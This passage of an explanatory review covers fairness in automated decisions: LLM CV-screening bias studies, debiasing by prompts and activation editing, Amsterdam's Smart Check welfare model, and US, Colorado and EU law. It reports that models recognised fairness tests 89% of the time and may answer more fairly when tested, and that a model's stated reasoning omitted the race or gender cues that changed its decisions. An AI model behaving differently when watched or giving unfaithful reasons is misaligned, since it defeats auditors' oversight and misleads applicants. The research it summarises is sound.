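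The fairness criterion also matters, because a recession can make a model violate equal opportunity but not demographic parity. A claim that robustness and fairness go together, or that they conflict, is therefore of little use without a specified criterion and threat.

### How far to trust these results

All six studies that proposed or tested a joint training method on tabular data used the 1994 Adult data, and four of them used COMPAS. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested fairness methods on one dataset at a time, usually one of these two or the German credit data. It also cites earlier work showing that results can depend on how researchers split a dataset into training and test records. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a single pretrained model that offers a range of trade-offs between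 accuracy and fairness without retraining, but it does not measure robustness.

Robustness also means something different in each study, so nobody can rank their methods against each other. SenSR resists changes to sex and race, FR-Train resists flipped labels, and CAPIFY resists small changes to background factors. None of the experiments tested a model on people from a later year or another place, though that is the kind of change a lender is most likely to face.

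Tuning is another weakness. Roh and colleagues adjusted the fairness methods until their approval ratios were similar, then compared accuracy. That comparison is reasonable if the goal is a ratio of about 0.8, but another method might be the most accurate at a different ratio or under equal opportunity. For each dataset, Chai and Wang chose the largest attack at which training still worked, 0.2 for Adult and 0.005 for COMPAS. Their results show that a model can resist the attacks it was able to train on, which may be far smaller than the changes a real applicant could make.

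A lender can learn a lot without these methods. It can list the recessions, errors and frauds it worries about, then calculate the accuracy and the approval rates for each group under a few candidate rules in each case. This would have been enough for the invented lender to find the fourth rule.

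## Language models as decision-makers

The invented lender can work out how each of its rules will behave because its model uses a fixed list of features, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no such list. An employer gives it a job description, a CV and some instructions in ordinary English, and it returns a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Anything in the text can affect the result, including a hobby or the way a sentence is phrased. The model may also have no information about how the employer's past hires turned out. Many organisations use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026).

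A language model's assessment of a job candidate depends on whether the employer asks for a score, a yes-or-no answer or a comparison. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, after adding or removing particular qualifications. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected these changes more reliably than yes-or-no answers did. For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered one model's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. When the models compared two CVs, all four chose the stronger candidate far more often if that CV came second, and two chose the stronger candidate less than half the time if that CV came first.

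*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested whether screening decisions changed when CVs were presented differently but described the same competence. Two keyword-matching methods changed 4% and 5% of their decisions, and the language models changed a larger share. The models that were better at recognising qualified candidates were not necessarily more stable.

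Language models are also good at combining weak hints about a protected trait, so removing names from CVs does little to hide it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to anonymised CVs written for jobs in Singapore. Models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender from the activities and hobbies. Even when every CV listed only English, in Chen and Xiao's *Beyond the Name* (2026), models identified a candidate's background about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. With the weakest hints, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

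### The paired test

To test for bias, researchers give a model copies of an application that differ only in a signal of a protected trait, such as a name or graduation year. If the model consistently treats the copies differently, the signal must be the cause. The method comes from experiments in which economists sent fictitious CVs to employers.

A paired test doesn't require knowing which applicants would do the job well. It checks individual fairness in the simplest case, where two applicants are identical for the purpose of the job and the distance between them is zero. It only approximates counterfactual fairness, because it changes the name but not the schooling or work history that the person's group may have influenced. Demographic parity doesn't require data on job performance either, since an employer can compare selection rates among its real applicants. Equal opportunity, equalized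 odds, predictive parity and calibration do require this data, which an employer has only for the people it hires.

Passing a paired test therefore does not show that a model approves groups at equal rates or picks good candidates. The invented lender would pass perfectly despite its 30-point gap in approval rates, because its scores ignore group membership. Castleman partly tests whether models pick good candidates, using CVs written so that one candidate is better qualified than another. Many models did not consistently choose the better candidate, and they did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified.

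### Tests of models released in 2026

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. They added one line to each CV, which either stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin or gave a name that suggested one. Neither model's scores differed significantly between groups. The researchers also tested JEV and Laya, two "decision models" that return probabilities without writing text.

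The table shows what share of the top five candidates for each job dropped out of the top five when the researchers reran the same CVs, and what share dropped out when the researchers added a line. The AUC comes from a separate set of CVs labelled by whether each one suited the job.

| Model | Dropped out on identical reruns | Dropped out after the added line | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50% | 0.647 |
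| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% | 0.636 |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% | 0.632 |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% | 0.520 |

With GPT-6 Luna, three in ten shortlisted candidates would lose their places if the employer ran the model again. Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness would allow this, since identical CVs have the same chance. But the employer didn't choose this randomness, and the applicants don't know about it. It can also hide small biases. JEV is much steadier, and its scores did differ significantly between groups, though by at most 0.37 points out of 100. Laya gives the same answer every time, but one extra line can easily change that answer, and it ranks candidates hardly better than guessing. The other three are only moderately better than guessing, which seems a more serious problem for applicants than the differences between groups.

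In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on decisions in hiring, lending and emergency medical care. They found no statistically significant differences in 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of tests. Black job applicants were rated about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant. The hiring data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. In lending and medicine, the test could have missed penalties two to four times as large. Being listed first improved a person's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect comparable to or larger than any effect of race or gender.

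Models may detect such tests and give fairer answers than usual. When four candidates differed only in name, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked the purpose of the request, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used candidates of varying quality and balanced the names across them. The models then mentioned fairness only 2% of the time, so the rankings from these disguised tests are better evidence.

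Neither study tested for age bias, for which the evidence is more consistent. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten openly available models to choose between two candidates for an interview. All ten were less likely to choose a candidate over 45 than one under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Eight showed a stronger bias against older candidates than their own earlier versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and behave as assistants.

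That later training also made the models agree more. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this agreement is about qualifications, and because each choice was between two people, models that agreed completely would all reject half of the candidates. But the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. If employers all use similar models, an older applicant has less chance than a younger one of finding an employer that decides differently.

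### Why studies disagree about the direction of bias

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between older and newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications with typically Black and typically White names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected only the White candidate for an interview in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It also favoured men by 1.9 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White or male candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

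Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to make models behave well caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023. Bone and colleagues compared the same models before and after such training, and found an average shift of 1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female candidates. The shift on race came almost entirely from two of the ten models.

Tan and colleagues found the opposite bias in Singapore. Across 18 models, Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best and Malay and Indian women worst. In direct comparisons, the best group's win rate was on average 6.5 points above the worst group's. Training against bias may have covered American names better than Singaporean hobbies. Unlike a name, a language or hobby can suggest a skill as well as an ethnicity. When only the stated languages differed, all four models tested still favoured the Chinese version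 most often. The adverts required no particular language, though some employers in Singapore might reasonably value Mandarin.

The task can also matter. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models to choose between researchers requesting academic resources. Some models favoured people from poorer regions, apparently treating nationality as a sign of need. Two smaller models chose the researcher from the Global North 85% and 70% of the time.

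Other apparent biases come from the test format. Chen and Xiao found that when models had to pick one of two equally qualified candidates, they seemed to select minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When they scored candidates separately, any shared difference between ethnic groups was below 0.13 points out of 100. Forced choice does not explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test about allocating charitable aid, reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and did not find it.

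An average effect of zero can also hide large differences for individuals. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. But one model gave the same CV 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", and other gaps went in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, so some may be due to chance.

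### Removing bias with instructions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of the problem, suggested that it was easy to solve. The study tested Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, on 70 kinds of decision, from loans to parole. It measured bias as a difference in log odds, where a score of 1 raises a 50% chance of approval to 73%. The model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and was biased against people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when only names indicated these traits.

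Adding a sentence or two to the prompt removed most of the bias. Two of the most effective additions were a statement that discrimination is illegal and an instruction to ignore the person's demographic details. They reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the additions did not work by making the model give everyone the same decision.

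Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that instructing models to avoid bias is a fragile solution. With these instructions and simple prompts, the models they tested showed almost no bias. They then kept the instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with identical CVs. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

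Removing language about diversity from the company description made little difference to the bias. Asking the models to reason before deciding eliminated it, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that a prompt that passed one test will still work after someone edits the job description.

### Editing the model's internal representations

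Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model itself. A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at a series of layers. Their method finds the part of these numbers that tracks race or gender and sets it to a neutral value.

1. Run the model on invented cases that mention people of two groups, and record the activations at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's and rescale the result, which gives a direction u of length 1.
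3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
4. When the model reads a real CV, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the two groups' activations average 3 and 1 along the direction, so the midpoint is 2. Every activation, including one at 2.8, moves to 2 along that direction. The direction then no longer distinguishes the groups, and the rest of each activation stays the same.

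This reduced the gaps in four openly available models to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. Since the researchers had found the direction using other texts, this is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and not just responding to its prestige.

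After editing, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two versions of Gemma-3. In settings where the models had not been biased, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither figure measures whether the edited models were better or worse at choosing good candidates. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have. Because it is a form of fairness through unawareness, it cannot close gaps that come from differences in qualifications.

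### Whether a model's reasons can support recourse

Language models readily write reasons for a decision and advice on how to change it, but neither is reliable.

Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 CVs for which changing the signal of race or gender had reversed the decision. The reasoning never mentioned either trait, so an applicant who relied on it would not know there was anything to contest. Asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias either. In Tan and colleagues' direct comparisons, it widened the average gap between groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points, though the gap narrowed for some models.

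In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how a case would have to differ for their own prediction to change, then gave them the altered case. The suggested changes usually worked but were far too large. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house the test allowed. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small, and the average success rate for income predictions fell from 97% to 36%. These models are now old, but the researchers found no clear sign that more capable ones did better.

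The problem is easier when fixed rules make the decision and the language model only explains it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family refused public housing in the US because its assets are too high and it already owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. One model mentioned only the assets, which was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

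When someone is refused for several reasons, fixing one reverses the decision only if the same change also removes all the others. This almost never happened in six of the seven sets of rules that Arunkumar V studied. In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, the strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision. Some small models did so less than half the time. With four or more independent reasons, even most of the models that reasoned before answering fell below 80%. These figures are generous because an explanation counted as a success even if it didn't say which change to the facts it cited would work. Checking that the stated reason was true did not reveal the failures. Asking small models to list every rule that applied made their explanations more useful.

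When the language model makes the decision itself, there are no rules to check the advice against, so the employer has to edit the application as the advice suggests and rerun the model. It has to do this several times, because a rejected candidate might get through on an identical rerun. It might be better for the language model to extract facts from the application and for a fixed rule to decide. The employer could then use Ustun and colleagues' exact search for recourse. But the extraction can also fail. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV and asked the models to check for each one, detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%. Applicants would need to be able to see and correct the extracted facts.

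## Law and public practice: who sets the constraints

Someone who can see and correct every fact about herself still depends on choices other people made about the decision rule. They chose which definition of fairness it should satisfy, how large a gap between groups it may leave, and how much accuracy to give up. Developers often make these choices, sometimes without noticing, and courts, legislators and city councils have also tried to make them.

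### Fair decisions in an unequal society

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness. Its test is whether the rule for a single decision, such as whether to detain a defendant, treats people equally given how they are at that moment. Substantive algorithmic fairness also takes into account why the groups differed beforehand and how an unfavourable decision affects people afterwards.

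If a court could predict perfectly who will reoffend, its predictions would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute. It would still detain a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants, because a larger share of black defendants reoffend. Green attributes that difference to past and present discrimination and argues that the court would be punishing black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

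Green therefore first asks whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the formal definitions are good enough. Otherwise reformers should address the causes, for instance through housing and education, or the consequences, by detaining fewer people and supporting high-risk defendants. According to Green, several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Algorithms can support these reforms, for example by finding old criminal records that the state should clear.

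Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility theorems, but that is true only loosely, because base rates still differ in the meantime. If a high-risk label brought help instead of jail, unequal error rates would do less harm, but a judge deciding a case today would still need a rule. Similarly, the invented lender could make refusals less damaging, perhaps by offering a small loan that builds a credit record, but it can do little about why members of B earn less.

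In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds meet this definition, but demographic parity does not. The researchers argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so metrics that accept existing inequality as the baseline conflict with the law's purpose. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems* summarises this conclusion for a general audience.

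Hardt and colleagues had considered the same property an advantage of their definitions. The disagreement is about whether unequal repayment rates are the lender's responsibility, not about the mathematics.

One objection to letting developers set fairness constraints is that they have no authority to redistribute. If a bank's data scientists lower the cutoff for group B, shareholders or other borrowers pay, and unelected employees have decided who benefits. This is a serious objection to a developer who quietly picks demographic parity. But it also applies to a developer who leaves out a fairness constraint, because that choice also affects who gets loans or nursing care. The company that trained a health-care algorithm to predict costs moved extra care away from Black patients, also without a public vote.

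The objection is stronger as an argument about who should choose. Green cites the argument in earlier work that the choice of metric is political and should be made democratically, and would extend it to whether an agency uses an algorithm at all. Amsterdam came closer than most governments to making such choices democratically.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists who obtained the city's screening model and its test results. The city began designing the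 model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, with up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Staff would then check the flagged application, investigate it and make the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register.

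*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the following results for the first version. A false positive here is someone who was flagged but whose application needed no investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
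| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. Unequal base rates are again part of the reason. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 60% of the others.

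The city chose to equalize the second row, which it called the false positive share. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation is the main harm and that groups should bear it equally. This sounds natural, but the measure has an odd property. If p is the share of a group that needs investigation and FPR is the false positive rate in the third row, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR.

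A group with a higher p has fewer members who could be wrongly flagged, so equal false positive shares put each of them at greater risk. If both groups had a false positive share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

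Selective labels could explain why a model trained on the caseworkers' investigations ended up with the reverse of their bias. If caseworkers sent non-Dutch applicants to investigators only when the evidence was strong, a larger share of those investigations would find errors. A model trained on the results would then rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The 40 Western applicants who needed investigation and the 40 non-Western applicants who didn't each get a weight of 1.25, and everyone else gets 0.83. Half of each group's total weight then belongs to people who needed investigation, so the weighted data contain no connection between nationality and needing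 investigation. This makes the data more accurate if the connection came from how the city chose its cases, but less accurate if non-Western applicants really did need investigation more often.

On the test data, reweighting by nationality gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew. Lighthouse Reports also found that the first version wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, a gap the city had not looked for, and that the reweighting widened it.

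In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the city intended, and investigations were hardly any more likely to find errors than before. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cutoff was too low. This is plausible because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the cutoff could have reduced investigations, but it would not obviously have fixed the reversed bias.

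The city's own account, *Slimme Check* (openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), is more favorable to the model. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, and the journalists' version relies on totals that the city supplied, some of which the city could not reproduce when it reran the analysis.

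The pilot's result on bias may fairly be called inconclusive. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women. It would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the model treated men and women alike. The same relative difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the model had wrongly flagged 180 men and 220 women. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not establish that the model was unbiased.

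### Who objected and who decided

The city had consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the Participation Council told the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing everyone's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables, then continued. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

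Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the project, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. The result for parents suggests he was right to worry. In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project, and later that month the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city council backed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

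Stopping was defensible given what a wrongful investigation can do to someone, but no screening method could meet a standard of certainty. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased, and according to the Pulitzer Center it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The welfare recipients objected to more than the statistics. One member of the Participation Council said they had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. They wanted less distrust and higher benefits, which no fairness metric measures. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. That would be close to what Green recommends, and a false positive would mean little more than an unnecessary letter.

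### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. Green connects disparate treatment with formal equality and disparate impact partly with substantive equality. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

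A disparate-impact case about hiring has three steps. The applicants show that a practice selects one group at a much lower rate. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if the employer refused an alternative that would serve the business equally well with less disparity. Equally accurate models can treat groups differently, so a model with less disparity may be such an alternative.

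For the first step, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978. Under this rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The rule was written for employment, but the arithmetic works for loans. The invented lender approves 60% of B and 90% of A, a ratio of 0.67, so it fails. The rule is crude because the result depends on whether one compares selections or rejections. An employer that hires 1% of one group and 2% of another has a selection ratio of 0.5, but its rejection rates are nearly equal, at 99% and 98%. The guidelines partly allow for this, since agencies can also consider statistical significance and the number of people involved.

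Disparate impact law gives organisations a reason to narrow gaps between groups, but disparate treatment law rules out the most accurate way to do so, which is to set a separate cutoff for each group. With separate cutoffs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. Green notes that a higher risk threshold for black defendants would often be unlawful for this reason, even though it would favour them. In 1991, Congress banned adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

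Developers have more freedom before they deploy a model. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case if it kept the results. This suggests that an employer is safer comparing several models in advance and choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups than changing the results once it knows who has passed.

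Federal policy has moved against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B narrowed it in lending. Neither change relaxes the ban on disparate treatment, so a US lender is under less federal pressure to close a 30-point gap but is still prohibited from using separate cutoffs to do so. Rejected job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

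### Suing the company that made the software

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software, which employers use to handle job applications, discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The case tests whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring decisions. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. The judge has since refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

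On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. The court has not yet ruled, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

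One of Workday's arguments shows how hard it is to prove a disparity from outside. The company points out that applicants in the lawsuit report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, whichever employer they applied to. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age among all applicants, with and without the features.

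Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. Here, leaving a protected trait out of the records removes the means of checking for discrimination, even though it may look like a precaution against it.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and in May the state replaced it with a law that *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes as mainly about notices.

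The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers tools that make, guide or assist important decisions about people, in areas such as lending, hiring, housing, insurance and public benefits, if a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The right it gives people to correct their personal data does not cover scores or predictions.

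California's rules begin on the same day. They are narrower because they apply only if the tool substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer can avoid them by having a recruiter with real authority review each case. They are stronger because, when they do apply, the business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

Colorado left discrimination itself to older laws. A court would divide responsibility between a tool's developer and its user according to their relative fault, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Contracts can no longer shift liability for a party's own discrimination, so the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks companies should review their AI contracts immediately.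 These rules would matter in a case like Mobley's, where the vendor and the employer can each blame the other.

How strictly the state will enforce the law is unclear. When the attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026, it said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The objection has some merit, but the same vagueness could equally leave applicants unprotected, since bias in models is rarely intentional.

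### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on providers of high-risk systems before anyone complains. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, which directly concerns models that fail in another hospital or country.

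Article 15 requires systems to have "appropriate" accuracy and to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, they also need protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. Systems that keep learning in use must be designed to limit the risk that their biased outputs become training data.

A provider needs data on people's ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but EU data protection law normally forbids it to process such data. The EU AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The exception applies only if the provider strictly needs the data and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must also restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so a provider can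 test for bias by either without the exception.

The duty to delete seems to favour fairness methods that need ethnicity only during training. A provider could train a model under a fairness constraint and then erase the ethnicity data. Using separate cutoffs for each ethnic group would require every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use, and would probably also be direct discrimination.

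These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which also include recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, is already advising insurers on how to use the 16-month delay.

A model like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Amsterdam had already done much of what Article 10 requires, including testing for bias and trying to correct it, but the bias came back in another form. The Act can oblige a provider to look for bias and act on it, but it does not define how much bias is acceptable.

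Courts will have to decide this under discrimination law, and they do not use a fixed formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European judges weigh each case in context, so no metric can replace them. They suggest that courts start with a standard measure that compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved. For the invented lender, B makes up 80% of those refused and 40% of those approved. Courts can also limit the comparison to people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Among applicants with the same score, the lender's disparity disappears, so the result depends on whether a judge accepts the score as legitimate.

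Lawyers and engineers still find it hard to connect their tests. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that both fields often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A Dutch report, *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), says both professions are often unsure where quantitative methods overlap with the legal test.

### What is left to the lender

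US law fairly clearly forbids a lender to use separate cutoffs for different groups to achieve equality, even when that would lose the least accuracy. The table shows how this affects the invented lender. The recession again cuts the repayment rate to 40% for people who score 0.6, and the last column is B's approval rate divided by A's.

| Rule | One rule for both groups | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, recession | Ratio |
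|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone above 0.5 | yes | 75% | 70% | 0.67 |
| The same, plus 37.5% of those who score 0.2, by lottery | yes | 69.4% | 64.4% | 0.80 |
| Approve 0.8 in A, and 0.8 or 0.6 in B | no | 73% | 72% | 0.86 |
| Collect rent records, then approve everyone above 0.5 | yes | 76.5% | 71.5% | 0.78 |

The third rule passes the four-fifths test easily, but its separate cutoffs are unlawful. If the lender uses its three scores and applies one rule to everyone, it can reach a ratio of 0.8 only by losing at least 5.6 points of accuracy. To keep to that smallest loss, it must lend to 188 people who have a one in five chance of repaying. Few courts would consider this an alternative that serves the business equally well. If the lender also collects rent records, it nearly passes the test and makes more accurate decisions, so this is the best lawful option here, provided such records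 exist and are reliable.

The lender decides much else. Neither US law nor the AI Act specifies whether it should aim for equal approval rates or equal error rates, or which recessions and attacks it should prepare for. The AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and attention to bias, but does not set out which takes priority when they conflict. An EU lender could comply with Article 15 whether it declared an accuracy of 75% or 70%.

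A public agency is just as free to choose its measure, and Amsterdam's choice of the false positive share shows how much can depend on that decision. Before training a model, an agency could publish the measure it plans to use, what that measure would permit and how large a gap would make the agency stop, and then put this to a vote. Amsterdam's elected council voted after the pilot had ended.
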